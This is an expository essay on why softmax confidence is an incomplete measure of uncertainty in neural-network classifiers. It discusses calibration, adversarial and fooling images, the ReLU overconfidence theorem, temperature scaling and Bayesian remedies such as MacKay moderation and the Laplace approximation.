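# Why softmax confidence is an incomplete measure of model uncertainty

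## What softmax confidence is, and two kinds of uncertainty

Softmax confidence is the largest of the probabilities that a neural network classifier assigns to its classes. The classifier sorts inputs into fixed categories, such as images of handwritten digits into the classes 0 to 9, using many numerical values called parameters, which are adjusted during training. Almost all neural network classifiers already return a probability for each class, so engineers often use the largest one to measure the model's uncertainty. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives two uses for such a measure. A self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors when its obstruction-detection network has low confidence, and an automated diagnosis system should pass the case to a doctor when its confidence is low. Both uses require a measure that falls when the model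 is likely to be wrong. Researchers disagree about how well softmax confidence does this when an input is unlike the training data or someone has deliberately altered it.

### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier computes one raw score for each class, the logit. Logits can be negative or larger than one, and they need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. With K classes and logits z₁ to z_K, the probability of class i is

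$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a classifier has three classes, the digits 1, 7 and 4, and an image produces the logits 4, 2 and 1. The exponentials are 54.60, 7.39 and 2.72, and their sum is 64.71. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The classifier predicts "1", and its class confidence, the largest of the three probabilities, is 84.4%.

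Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Subtracting 10 from each logit, to get −6, −8 and −9, leaves the probabilities unchanged. Doubling the logits to 8, 4 and 2 widens the differences and raises the top class's confidence from 84.4% to 98.0%, although the ranking of the classes stays the same. The probabilities also add to one whatever the input is, with no share for "none of these". A classifier given a photograph of a shoe still divides the full 100% among the three digits, and the closest it can come to abstaining is an even split.

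Class confidence ignores how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes. Predictive entropy takes all of them into account:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log K, when all K classes are equally likely. The example above has an entropy of 0.52 (with natural logarithms), against a maximum of 1.10 for three classes. Predictions of 50/50/0 and 50/25/25 have the same highest probability but entropies of 0.69 and 1.04. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) uses "softmax confidence" for either measure, since both are calculated from the same probabilities.

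### One setting of the parameters

Training starts from a set of labelled examples and adjusts the parameters to lower a loss. For classifiers the usual loss is cross-entropy, which charges the model the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. If the image in the example really is a 1, the charge is 0.17. If it is a 7 the charge is 2.17, and if it is a 4 it is 3.17. Confident mistakes therefore cost far more than hesitant ones. Developers commonly add a penalty on large weights, and the outcome, in the notation of Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, is

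$$\hat{\omega} = \arg\min_{\omega} \left[ -\sum_{i} \log p(y_i \mid x_i, \omega) + \lambda \sum_{l} \lVert W_l \rVert^2 \right]$$

where ω stands for all the parameters, W_l for the weights in layer l, and λ for the strength of the penalty.

A good reason to treat the outputs of this procedure as probabilities is that expected cross-entropy is lowest exactly when the predicted probabilities match the true ones, a standard result that Guo and colleagues cite. But this expectation is an average over the whole population of inputs, and training uses a finite sample. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still lower the loss by making the same predictions more confident, much as doubling the logits did above.

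Training produces a point estimate, which is a single setting of the parameters, ω̂. The softmax output is therefore p(y | x, ω̂), the probability of label y for input x given the parameters ω̂. Training again from a different random start produces another setting, which may fit the training data about as well but give different probabilities for a new image.

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a probability distribution over parameter settings before any data come in. The posterior is the distribution after the data, found by multiplying each setting's prior probability by the probability that setting gives the observed labels, then rescaling so that everything adds to one. Settings that fit the data badly lose weight, while settings that fit it equally well keep the same weights relative to each other. Smith and Gal point out that the ordinary trained setting ω̂ is a peak of the posterior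 if the loss is cross-entropy and the prior is a bell curve centred on zero. Ordinary training therefore finds a peak of the posterior but doesn't measure its width. The Bayesian alternative is to average the predictions over the whole posterior, which statisticians call marginalising.

### Ambiguous data and missing knowledge

A prediction can be uncertain because the posterior is wide or because the world is noisy. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might give even odds in both cases, but could look the word up in a dictionary. Uncertainty about the toss is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from randomness or ambiguity in the data and more data would not remove it. Uncertainty about the word is epistemic,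 meaning that it comes from not knowing which model is right and more data could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman also borrow an example in which a weather forecaster can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or can estimate it at 20% and be unsure of that estimate because she has little data.

Pearce and colleagues set out a standard pair of examples for classifiers, both involving a network trained on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The network should be uncertain about a stroke halfway between a 1 and a 7, because the two classes overlap at that point. This uncertainty is aleatoric. If half the people who draw that stroke mean a 1 and half mean a 7, an even split is the correct answer. The network should also be uncertain about a photograph of clothing, because nothing in its training bears on such an input. This uncertainty is epistemic, and no split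 of the probability among the ten digits would be correct. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) goes further and treats aleatoric uncertainty as meaningful only for inputs that the source of the training data could produce. If that source never produces photographs of clothing, the true proportion of 7s among them is undefined, because there are no such photographs to count.

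Inputs that are unfamiliar to a model don't always look strange. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) lists a digit with a small background disturbance, of a kind missing from the training data, as a common cause of epistemic uncertainty. A person would read the digit without noticing the disturbance.

A network that returns 50% for "1" and 50% for "7" might have met an ambiguous stroke or an unfamiliar input it has no basis for classifying, and its output doesn't distinguish the two. Smith and Gal object that predictive entropy has the same limitation. They prefer mutual information, which measures how much predictions vary across parameter settings drawn from the posterior. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the source of uncertainty may not matter when a system must decide immediately. It does matter when the system can refuse, wait or collect more data. For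 example, a human label for the unfamiliar input is more useful for training than another label for the ambiguous stroke, which would add very little.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman divide epistemic uncertainty into two parts. The first comes from the gap between the trained predictor and the best predictor the chosen type of model could express, which shrinks with more and better data. The second comes from the gap between that best predictor and the truth, which depends on whether the chosen type of model was right. A posterior over one network's parameters covers only the first part, because if the type of model is wrong, every parameter setting in the posterior is wrong too.

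The word "reducible" in the textbook definition is also a problem. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that two overlapping classes can become separable once an additional feature is measured, so uncertainty that is irreducible from the pixels alone might vanish with a record of how the pen moved. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves a theorem about this difficulty by constructing a case in which the uncertainty is not randomness, yet no amount of data from the source the model will face in use reduces it. A single observation obtained in a different way removes it entirely.

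Definitions of the epistemic part can contradict one another. *Position* (2025), a paper on language-model agents, describes a learner that has narrowed an unknown probability to two candidates, 0 and 1. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement among the candidates, but close to zero if it means the number of models that remain possible. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) considers the two-way division incoherent and proposes a replacement. The contrast between the ambiguous digit and the photograph of clothing is still reasonably useful despite these objections, but anyone who wants a formula for the epistemic part has to choose among the definitions.

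### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Guo and colleagues give the example that out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. The usual test sorts predictions into bins by confidence, measures the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it. The result is called the expected calibration error, and a perfect score is zero.

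Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that a 110-layer network was on average substantially more confident than it was accurate, whereas the confidence of a 5-layer network closely matched its accuracy. More recent image models tend to be underconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested several on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. ConvNeXt, a newer design, was right 86.2% of the time but underconfident, with a calibration error of 0.094. The Vision Transformer, an older design, was less accurate at 81.8% but had a calibration error of only 0.038. Temperature scaling, a simple correction that divides every logit by the same constant, reduced ConvNeXt's error to 0.016 without changing its predicted classes.

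Softmax confidence can be well calibrated, or can be made so with little effort, but calibration is a property of many predictions taken together. A classifier that gave each of ten equally common digits a probability of 10%, whatever the image, would be perfectly calibrated but useless. Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that a patient wants to know how reliable a test result is in her own case, rather than on average across all patients. Calibration measured on one population of inputs also may not hold on another. When Hekler and colleagues corrected another recent model, EVA, with temperature scaling and then tested it on the most heavily corrupted images, its calibration error was 0.034 higher than without the correction.

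### Adversarial inputs and fooling images

Softmax confidence is least reliable on inputs that someone has deliberately searched for to fool the model. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes these adversarial inputs as real examples with "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations" that lead a model to a wrong answer with high confidence. An attacker starts with an image that the model classifies correctly and looks for a small change that raises the model's error. "Small" often means that no pixel's value may change by more than a set limit, and the altered image can look identical to the original.

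Not everyone defines the term so narrowly. Smith and Gal say that no precise definition exists. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, includes any modified test input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave, regardless of the size of the change or the confidence of the answer. Confidence is the important part for understanding what softmax confidence measures, because a confidence of 40% would at least be a sign that the answer could be wrong.

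*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) introduced the term "fooling images" for images that people cannot recognise as anything but that a network assigns to a familiar class with near certainty, such as white-noise static labelled "lion". Adversarial inputs are also found by search, but they stay close to a real input, whereas fooling images resemble nothing in the training set. A better model would still label a slightly altered photograph of a lion correctly, but static has no correct label, so the only good response to it is low confidence.

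The photograph of clothing shown to a digit classifier has no right answer either, though nobody designed it to deceive. Like the fooling image, it is an out-of-distribution input, meaning a kind of input absent from the training data. It is less clear whether an adversarial input is out-of-distribution, since a human still sees the same lion.

Suppose a digit classifier returns 99% for the class 7. If the classifier is calibrated and the image comes from the same source as its training data, about 99 in 100 such predictions are correct. That guarantee no longer applies if the image is a handbag, or a 1 that someone has subtly altered. The output is still p(y | x, ω̂), which is calculated from a single setting of the parameters, ω̂, and so does not include uncertainty about the parameters themselves.

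## The case that class confidence leaves out uncertainty about the model

The argument runs in four steps:

1. The network's output, p(y | x, ω̂), is conditional on one setting of the parameters.
2. Many other settings fit the training data about as well, and they give different answers on inputs unlike that data.
3. Softmax uses only the logits that ω̂ produces, so its output has no term for what the other settings would have given.
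4. Class confidence can therefore be high for an input about which the data settle nothing.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a classifier separates only 1s from 7s, using a single layer of weights, and one corner pixel is blank in every training image. With two classes, the probability of "1" depends only on the gap between the two logits:

$$p(\text{"1"}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_1 - z_7)}}$$

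The corner pixel contributes its value times its weight to this gap. Its value is zero in every training image, so the labels carry no information about the weight, and the penalty on large weights pulls it to zero. Suppose a new image has a fully inked corner and its other pixels produce a gap of 4. The trained classifier returns 98.2% for "1" because its corner weight is zero. Changing that weight to −6 would fit the training labels exactly as well but return 11.9%. If the corner were blank, both weights would give 98.2%.

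Gal and Ghahramani (2015) write in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that softmax probabilities are "often erroneously interpreted as model confidence", and that a model can be uncertain even when its softmax output is high. They illustrate this with a sketch of a two-class problem. The training data occupy the middle of a line, and a curve fitted to the data extends past them on both sides. At a point far from the data, passing the curve's value through softmax gives class 1 a probability of 1. A shaded band around the curve shows the uncertainty about the function, and passing the whole band through softmax gives a less extreme result. Averaging over parameter settings uses this idea.

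The sketch and the corner pixel are idealised examples. It takes experiments to show whether real networks behave this way, and the best-known cases come from two 2014 studies.

### The panda and the fooling images

Goodfellow and colleagues took a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They calculated how the loss would respond to a change in each pixel, then moved every pixel by the same tiny amount in whichever direction raised the loss:

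$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here J is the loss, θ the parameters, y the correct label and ε the size of the change. The value of ε is 0.007, which matches the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. A person sees no difference between the two photographs, but GoogLeNet labelled the new one "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, far higher than its confidence in the correct label for the original. It labelled the pattern of changes alone "nematode", with 8.2% confidence.

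"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" attributes these errors to networks responding to their inputs in a largely linear way. Suppose a logit gap is a weighted sum of n pixel values, and the weights have an average size of m. Changing every pixel by ε in the direction that favours the wrong class then shifts the gap by εmn. With 10,000 pixels and an average weight of 0.1, changes of 0.007 add up to a shift of 7. That turns a gap of 2 in favour of the right class, or 88% confidence, into a gap of 5 in favour of the wrong one, or 99.3%. This explanation does not depend on the data leaving any parameters uncertain. The paper's panda example shows that class confidence can be badly wrong, but further evidence is needed to attribute the error to missing parameter uncertainty.

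Nguyen and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to generate images without starting from photographs. They tested the images on AlexNet, a network trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, and LeNet, a digit classifier with an error rate of 0.94% on MNIST. The algorithm kept the image that had received the highest confidence so far for each class. It then randomly changed one of these images and replaced the stored image for any class in which the changed image received higher confidence. One version of the algorithm changed pixels independently, which produces static. Another changed a small pattern-generating program, which produces regular shapes.

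Within 50 generations, each run had produced unrecognisable static that LeNet classified as each digit with at least 99.99% confidence. Static worked less well on AlexNet, where median confidence across the classes was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, though 45 classes reached 99%. Regular patterns reached a median of 88.11% on AlexNet after 5,000 generations, about the same as natural images. Many of these patterns contained a fragment of the class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball or orange on blue for a starfish. In those cases the network was responding to features that had reliably indicated the class in training, so the training data had some bearing on the image.

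The same study gives some direct evidence that networks that fit the data equally well can disagree elsewhere. Nguyen and colleagues took pairs of networks with the same design and training but different random starting weights, evolved fooling images against one, and showed them to the other. The two ImageNet networks gave the same label to 64.4% of the images, and the two MNIST networks to 46.0%. Two digit classifiers that each misclassify less than 1% of real test digits can disagree on at most about 2% of them, but the MNIST networks disagreed on 54% of the fooling images.

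This evidence is limited because the algorithm tuned each image to one network's peculiarities, which makes disagreement between the two networks more likely than on a random unfamiliar image, and because two networks are a very small sample of the settings that fit the data. The MNIST networks also gave 27.3% of the images the same label with at least 99% confidence each, so comparing the two would not reveal a problem on those images.

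If the missing uncertainty is epistemic, more data should reduce it. Nguyen and colleagues retrained AlexNet with 9,000 fooling images added as a separate class, and the network's median confidence on newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But after 15 rounds of the same retraining on MNIST, the evolutionary algorithm still found images that the network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence.

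### Confidence far from the training data

Nguyen and colleagues suspected a geometric cause. A classifier divides the whole space of possible inputs among its classes, including the vast parts that contain no training examples, so an image deep inside a class's region can receive high confidence even if it barely resembles the training data. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018), Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved a precise result of this kind for networks built with ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged.

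Each ReLU unit is either on or off for a given input. For inputs with the same on/off pattern, every layer only multiplies and adds, so the logits are an affine function of the input, f(x) = Vx + a. A network has finitely many such patterns, so it divides the input space into finitely many regions, each with its own V and a. Each region is convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points.

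Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α, so that αx travels along a ray from the origin. The ray can't leave a region and come back, because a convex region would have contained the stretch in between. Since there are only finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one and stay there. From that point on, the gap between the logits of classes k and l is

$$f_k(\alpha x) - f_l(\alpha x) = \alpha \langle v_k - v_l, x \rangle + a_k - a_l$$

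where v_k is the row of V that belongs to class k. If k is the class with the largest value of ⟨v_k, x⟩, the term multiplied by α is positive for every other class l, and every gap grows without bound. With two classes and the constants ignored, a gap of 1 gives a probability of 0.731. Scaling the input tenfold makes the gap 10 and the probability 0.99995.

The theorem states that for almost any input x and any ε > 0, there is an α and a class k such that the softmax probability of k at αx is at least 1 − ε. It requires that V never has two identical rows, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. The word "almost" excludes inputs for which two classes tie exactly.

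The proof does not use the training data. It holds for any parameters that meet the condition, including random ones before training, so near-certain confidence far enough along a ray is not evidence that the predicted class is right. It also holds for every parameter setting in the posterior, so each one gives near-certain confidence far from the data. Averaging their predictions can lower that confidence only if the settings favor different classes.

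Pixel values have a limited range, so nobody can scale an image up forever, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. To test how much this matters for ordinarily trained networks, they scaled up 10,000 images of random noise until the network reached 99.9% confidence, then moved the images back into the valid range and counted how many still received more than 95% confidence. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

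| Training data | Median scaling factor for 99.9% confidence | Images above 95% after return to valid range |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

High confidence almost always persisted after the images were made valid again. These images are unusual, though, because at a factor of 8.1, about seven in eight pixel values end up at their maximum.

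Softmax alone doesn't cause this behaviour. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function (RBF) networks, whose logits are sums of bumps centred on the training examples. Far from all the examples, every bump approaches zero, so the logits become nearly equal and the probabilities approach an even split. An RBF network is also a point estimate, yet its confidence falls far from the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a shallow RBF network misclassified 55.4% of adversarial digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. (They treated each class's output as a separate probability, so the figure can fall below the 10% minimum for a ten-class softmax.) They could not train deeper RBF networks well.

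Using a single parameter setting therefore allows unwarranted confidence but does not guarantee it. The RBF network also has no term for disagreement between parameter settings, yet its confidence decreases far from the training data because its designers chose a function with that shape.

### What a confident error proves

A single confident error, such as the panda, is compatible with confidence that is right on average. A calibrated classifier that returned 99% confidence on each of a million photographs would still mislabel about 10,000 of them, and the panda could be one of those. The panda is also a somewhat weak example, because *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision* (2018) describes the attack as having only "moderate but limited ability" to fool the model after geometric changes to the image.

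The argument also needs the premise that, on inputs the data don't cover, errors are far more frequent than the stated confidence implies. Goodfellow and colleagues provide figures for this, because they attacked whole test sets as well as single photographs. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a maxout network (one whose hidden units each output the largest of several weighted sums) misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. Its average confidence over all the altered digits was therefore at least 87% (0.894 × 0.976), so if it had been calibrated, at most 13% of its predictions would have been wrong.

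The attacker chose these inputs, but did so by starting from every digit in the MNIST test set and finding a confident error close to most of them. Such errors must therefore be common near real images, even if they are rare among the images that people naturally produce. Picking out rare failures from a large pool would not show this, because even a perfectly calibrated classifier makes some confident mistakes, and anyone could collect them by searching a million photographs.

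Tests without any search avoid the objection. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 samples of random noise to a maxout network trained on MNIST and counted an error whenever any digit received more than 50%. The network made this error on 98.35% of the samples, with an average confidence of 92.8%. Their noise included many values outside the range of real pixels, which probably increased the network's confidence. Hein and colleagues kept their noise within that range and smoothed it, and their MNIST network's average confidence was lower, at 46.3%. On photographs of clothing, the average was 65.4%. Both averages are much too high, since an even split among the ten digits would have given 10%.

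These results support the premise, but they also show that class confidence is sensitive to some unfamiliar inputs. The same network's confidence averaged 99.1% on real digits and was about a third lower on clothing. Pearce and colleagues argue that softmax confidence already carries useful information about epistemic uncertainty, so they would expect such a drop.

The drop in confidence disappears when someone searches for images that produce high confidence. Hein and colleagues started from their noise images and searched near each one for the image that made the network most confident. Average confidence on the resulting images rounded to 100.0% for the networks trained on each of the four datasets. They also attacked real test images. The CIFAR-10 network's confidence averaged 94.9% on the ordinary images and 100.0% on the altered ones, so an alarm triggered by low confidence would have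 flagged the ordinary images instead. The AUROC, here the chance that a random ordinary image receives higher confidence than a random altered one, was 3.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Even the stronger premise leaves a gap in the argument, because it establishes that confidence is too high on these inputs but not which of several possible reasons explains it. The parameter settings that fit the data might give different predictions for these inputs, which a single point estimate would not show. Or nearly all the settings might give the same confident but wrong prediction, perhaps because the type of network is wrong for the task, and then the posterior would contain little disagreement. Both of Nguyen and colleagues' networks gave some fooling images the same label, which suggests that this can happen.

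Hein and colleagues found that training can also lower a single network's confidence on unfamiliar inputs. They added noise images to the training data, searched around each one for the version on which the network was most confident, and trained the network to assign equal probability to every class there. The MNIST network's confidence on clothing fell from 65.4% to 23.9%, with almost no change in its accuracy on digits. But the CIFAR-10 network's confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs stayed at 76.4%. This training helps on inputs that resemble the noise the developers included, but it may do little for unfamiliar photographs that resemble the familiar ones.

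### Miscalibration as a rival explanation

A simpler diagnosis is that networks are generally overconfident, because training keeps enlarging the logits after the predicted classes are right. Guo and colleagues saw signs of this in a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100. Late in training, its error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the cross-entropy loss on the same images rose, so its probabilities got worse as its accuracy improved. If oversized logits are the whole problem, shrinking them would fix it without a distribution over parameters.

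Temperature scaling does this. The constant that divides the logits is called the temperature, T, and class confidence becomes

$$\hat{q} = \max_k \, \text{softmax}(z / T)_k$$

A temperature T above 1 makes the probabilities more even. With T = 2, the logits 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5, and class confidence falls from 84.4% to 62.9%. Developers choose T by minimising cross-entropy on a validation set of labelled examples held back from training, while keeping the network's own parameters fixed.

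With this simple method, Guo and colleagues reduced the same 110-layer network's calibration error from 12.67% to 0.96%. When they gave each class its own multiplier, the fitted multipliers were nearly equal, which suggests that on familiar data the fault was close to a single wrong constant. These results strongly support the rival diagnosis on the inputs they tested. However, they assumed that the training, validation and test sets all came from the same distribution. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) likewise describes the method as widely used for calibration within a single domain.

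A temperature T fitted on familiar data can't provide the missing term, because it is the same for every input. Suppose a two-class network produces a logit gap of 5 for a typical digit and 10 for an unfamiliar image, giving confidences of 99.3% and 99.995%. A temperature of 10 lowers the unfamiliar image's confidence to 73.1%, but it also lowers the digit's to 62.2%. No temperature can reverse their order when there are only two classes. The order can change somewhat with more classes, since the other logits matter too, but T still contains no information about whether the data cover the input. Hein and colleagues add that their theorem still holds under temperature scaling. Dividing by T makes the gap grow more slowly along the ray, so the network reaches the same confidence T times as far out.

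Their MNIST network also shows that these failures can occur without overconfidence on familiar data. Its accuracy on test digits was 99.5% and its average confidence was 99.1%, so it was very slightly underconfident on average, and temperature scaling would have had almost nothing to correct. Yet its average confidence was 65.4% on clothing images and 100.0% on the noise images found by search.

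The corner pixel shows why no correction of this type could be enough. The trained classifier gives that pixel a weight of zero, so its logits are the same whether the corner is blank or inked. Any confidence calculated from those logits alone must also be the same for both images. The images differ in how much the other weight settings disagree about them, and one setting's logits don't contain that information.

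## The case for averaging over the model's parameters

Marginalising supplies the missing information by computing a prediction with every parameter setting and averaging the results, with more weight on the settings that the data support better. The averaged prediction is

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \omega)\, p(\omega \mid D)\, d\omega$$

Here D is the training data, p(y | x, ω) is the softmax output of a network with parameters ω, and p(ω | D) is the posterior probability of those parameters. The integral is the continuous version of a weighted sum over all parameter settings. The result depends on the input and the training data but not on any one choice of ω. Using a point estimate amounts to putting all the posterior's weight on ω̂, which reduces the integral to p(y | x, ω̂).

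Suppose the corner pixel's weight could only be 0 or −6, and the posterior gave each value a probability of one half. For the image with the inked corner, the two weights give predictions of 98.2% and 11.9%, which average to 55.1%. For the same image with a blank corner, both predictions are 98.2%, and so is the average. The averaged prediction differs between the two images, although the trained classifier gives the same output for both.

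### MacKay's moderated output

Real weights can take any value, so the average usually has to be approximated. MacKay (1992), in *The evidence framework applied to classification networks*, argued that a classifier should return the averaged prediction, and proposed a simple way to estimate it by "moderation" of the output from the most probable weights.

With two classes, write a for the gap between the logits and σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) for the probability of the first class. If the values of a across the posterior follow a bell curve with mean m and variance s², the averaged prediction is approximately

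$$p \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\, s^2}}\right)$$

The average of σ over a bell curve has no exact formula, but the average of the cumulative normal distribution, Φ, does, so the derivation approximates σ(a) with Φ(√(π/8) a). The two functions have the same slope at zero and stay close elsewhere. Averaging Φ(√(π/8) a) over the bell curve gives Φ(√(π/8) m / √(1 + πs²/8)), and using the same approximation in reverse gives the result above.

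We can apply this to the corner pixel by treating the other weights as known. The labels carry no information about the corner weight, so its posterior is the same as its prior, a bell curve centred on zero. If the prior's variance is 16, the logit for the image with a fully inked corner has a mean of 4 and a variance of 16. The point estimate gives σ(4) = 0.982. The moderated output divides 4 by √(1 + 2π), or about 2.70, which gives σ(1.48) = 0.815. With a blank corner, the variance is zero, the divisor is 1 and the output stays at 0.982. The divisor acts like a temperature that varies by input, unlike the single temperature used in ordinary temperature scaling.

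Multiplying every pixel by ten (ignoring the limit on pixel values) raises the mean logit to 40 and its variance to 1,600, because variance grows with the square of the scale. The point estimate is then within 10⁻¹⁷ of 1, but the averaged prediction is only 0.831.

The average probability stops rising because, at this distance, each parameter setting gives one class or the other a probability near 1. The average is therefore close to the share of settings that favour the first class, and moving the input further out doesn't change that share. The logits across settings follow a bell curve whose mean is one standard deviation above zero, so 84.1% of settings favour the first class. The formula's limit, 0.831, is slightly lower because the formula is an approximation.

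### A bound on confidence far from the data

Hein and colleagues proved that a single ReLU network's confidence approaches 100% as inputs move away from the origin in nearly any direction. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) proved that averaging over the network's weights prevents this for two classes, even if only the last layer's weights are treated as uncertain.

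They treat all the earlier layers as a fixed function that turns an input x into a list of features, φ(x). The last layer's weights follow a bell curve with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, so the logit has mean μᵀφ and variance φᵀΣφ. Write z(x) for the moderated logit, the fraction inside MacKay's formula. As the input moves out along a ray, the theorem gives

$$\lim_{\delta \to \infty} \sigma(|z(\delta x)|) \;\le\; \sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\, \lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right)$$

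where λ_min(Σ) is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, meaning the variance in the direction in which the bell curve is narrowest. The mean logit can be no larger than ‖μ‖ times the length of φ, and its standard deviation can be no smaller than √λ_min times that length. As φ gets longer, the length cancels from the fraction, which leaves the bound. Kristiadi and colleagues also prove a similar bound for a bell curve over all the layers.

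A bound below one can still permit very high confidence. If ‖μ‖ is 10 and λ_min is 1, the bound is 0.9999999. Additional training data usually narrows the posterior, which raises the bound. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (Gal and Smith, 2018) makes a stronger claim, that averaging gives any input far enough from the training set a low output probability. In its small illustrative example, the functions that fit the data take rather arbitrary values elsewhere. In the corner-pixel example, by contrast, 84% of the settings agree on the class however far out the input moves. Confidence falls close to an even split only if the settings divide almost equally between the classes.

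The theorem also concerns inputs that move away without limit, whereas an adversarial change may be too small for a person to see. If such a change moves the mean logit from 4 to −4 but leaves the logit's variance at 0.5, the averaged prediction gives the wrong class a probability of 97.5%. Averaging would help only if the variance were much larger at the altered image, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that.

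### The Laplace approximation

The theorem starts from a given bell curve, which Kristiadi and colleagues obtained with the Laplace approximation. This method uses an ordinary trained network and needs no retraining. The network's trained weights, ω̂, are at a peak of the posterior. The method computes the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the negative logarithm of the posterior curves upwards around that peak, and inverts it to get Σ. The sharper the curvature, the more a small change in the weights would worsen the fit, and the smaller the variance.

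The Laplace approximation recovers the correct variance of 16 for the corner pixel's weight, because the training images contribute no curvature for that weight and the only curvature comes from the prior.

The full Hessian is impractical for most networks, since a network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Developers either restrict the calculation to the last layer or simplify the matrix for the whole network. The diagonal version ignores all correlations between weights, and the Kronecker-factored version keeps some of those within each layer. Users can compute two-class predictions with MacKay's formula, but with more classes they draw random weight settings from the bell curve and average the resulting softmax outputs.

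Kristiadi and colleagues first tested the last-layer version on pairs of classes that are hard to tell apart. Their unfamiliar inputs were 2,000 images of random noise with every pixel value multiplied by 100. In this test, AUROC is the chance that a familiar image receives higher confidence than a noise image.

| Training data (two classes) | Point estimate, familiar images | Point estimate, noise | Laplace, familiar images | Laplace, noise | Laplace AUROC |
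|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.9% | 100.0% | 79.4% | 67.5% | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 98.9% | 76.4% | 50.6% | 99.5% |
| SVHN | 99.4% | 98.8% | 80.7% | 51.2% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.5% | 100.0% | 66.7% | 53.5% | 93.6% |

Confidence on noise fell close to the 50% minimum on three of the four datasets, and confidence separated familiar images from noise almost perfectly on all but CIFAR-100. However, confidence on familiar images was also much lower. MacKay's formula divides the logit by a positive number, which never changes which of two classes the network predicts, so accuracy stayed the same. Confidence on digits still dropped by 20 points, which probably left the MNIST network badly underconfident.

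The experiment also favored the method, because the low confidence on noise images comes partly from tuning on noise and not only from uncertainty left by the training data. A wider prior lowers confidence everywhere, and Kristiadi and colleagues chose its variance after training, by rewarding accurate probabilities on held-out images and high entropy on noise images. They included noise because a choice based on familiar images alone would ignore the region they wanted to fix.

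With all the classes included and the noise multiplied by 2,000, the results were less consistent. On CIFAR-10, the last-layer version lowered confidence on noise from 98.7% to 17.4%, but on MNIST it lowered confidence only from 100.0% to 99.9%, with an AUROC of 9.6%. The Kronecker-factored version lowered confidence to 55.6% on the same MNIST noise, with an AUROC of 97.3%. Kristiadi and colleagues conclude that all the Bayesian methods perform well on distant inputs, but this is hard to reconcile with their last-layer result on MNIST. Their theorem covers only the two-class case, and a Bayesian treatment of the last layer alone can evidently fail with ten classes.

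The gains were smaller on unfamiliar images at their original scale. The MNIST network's average confidence on photographs of clothing was 66.3% with a point estimate, 56.0% with last-layer Laplace and 39.9% with the Kronecker-factored version. The AUROC rose only slightly, from 97.4% with the point estimate to 98.2% and 98.6%, respectively, because the point estimate already gave most clothing lower confidence than most digits. The diagonal version lowered average confidence on clothing to 42.5% but also reduced the AUROC to 96.3%.

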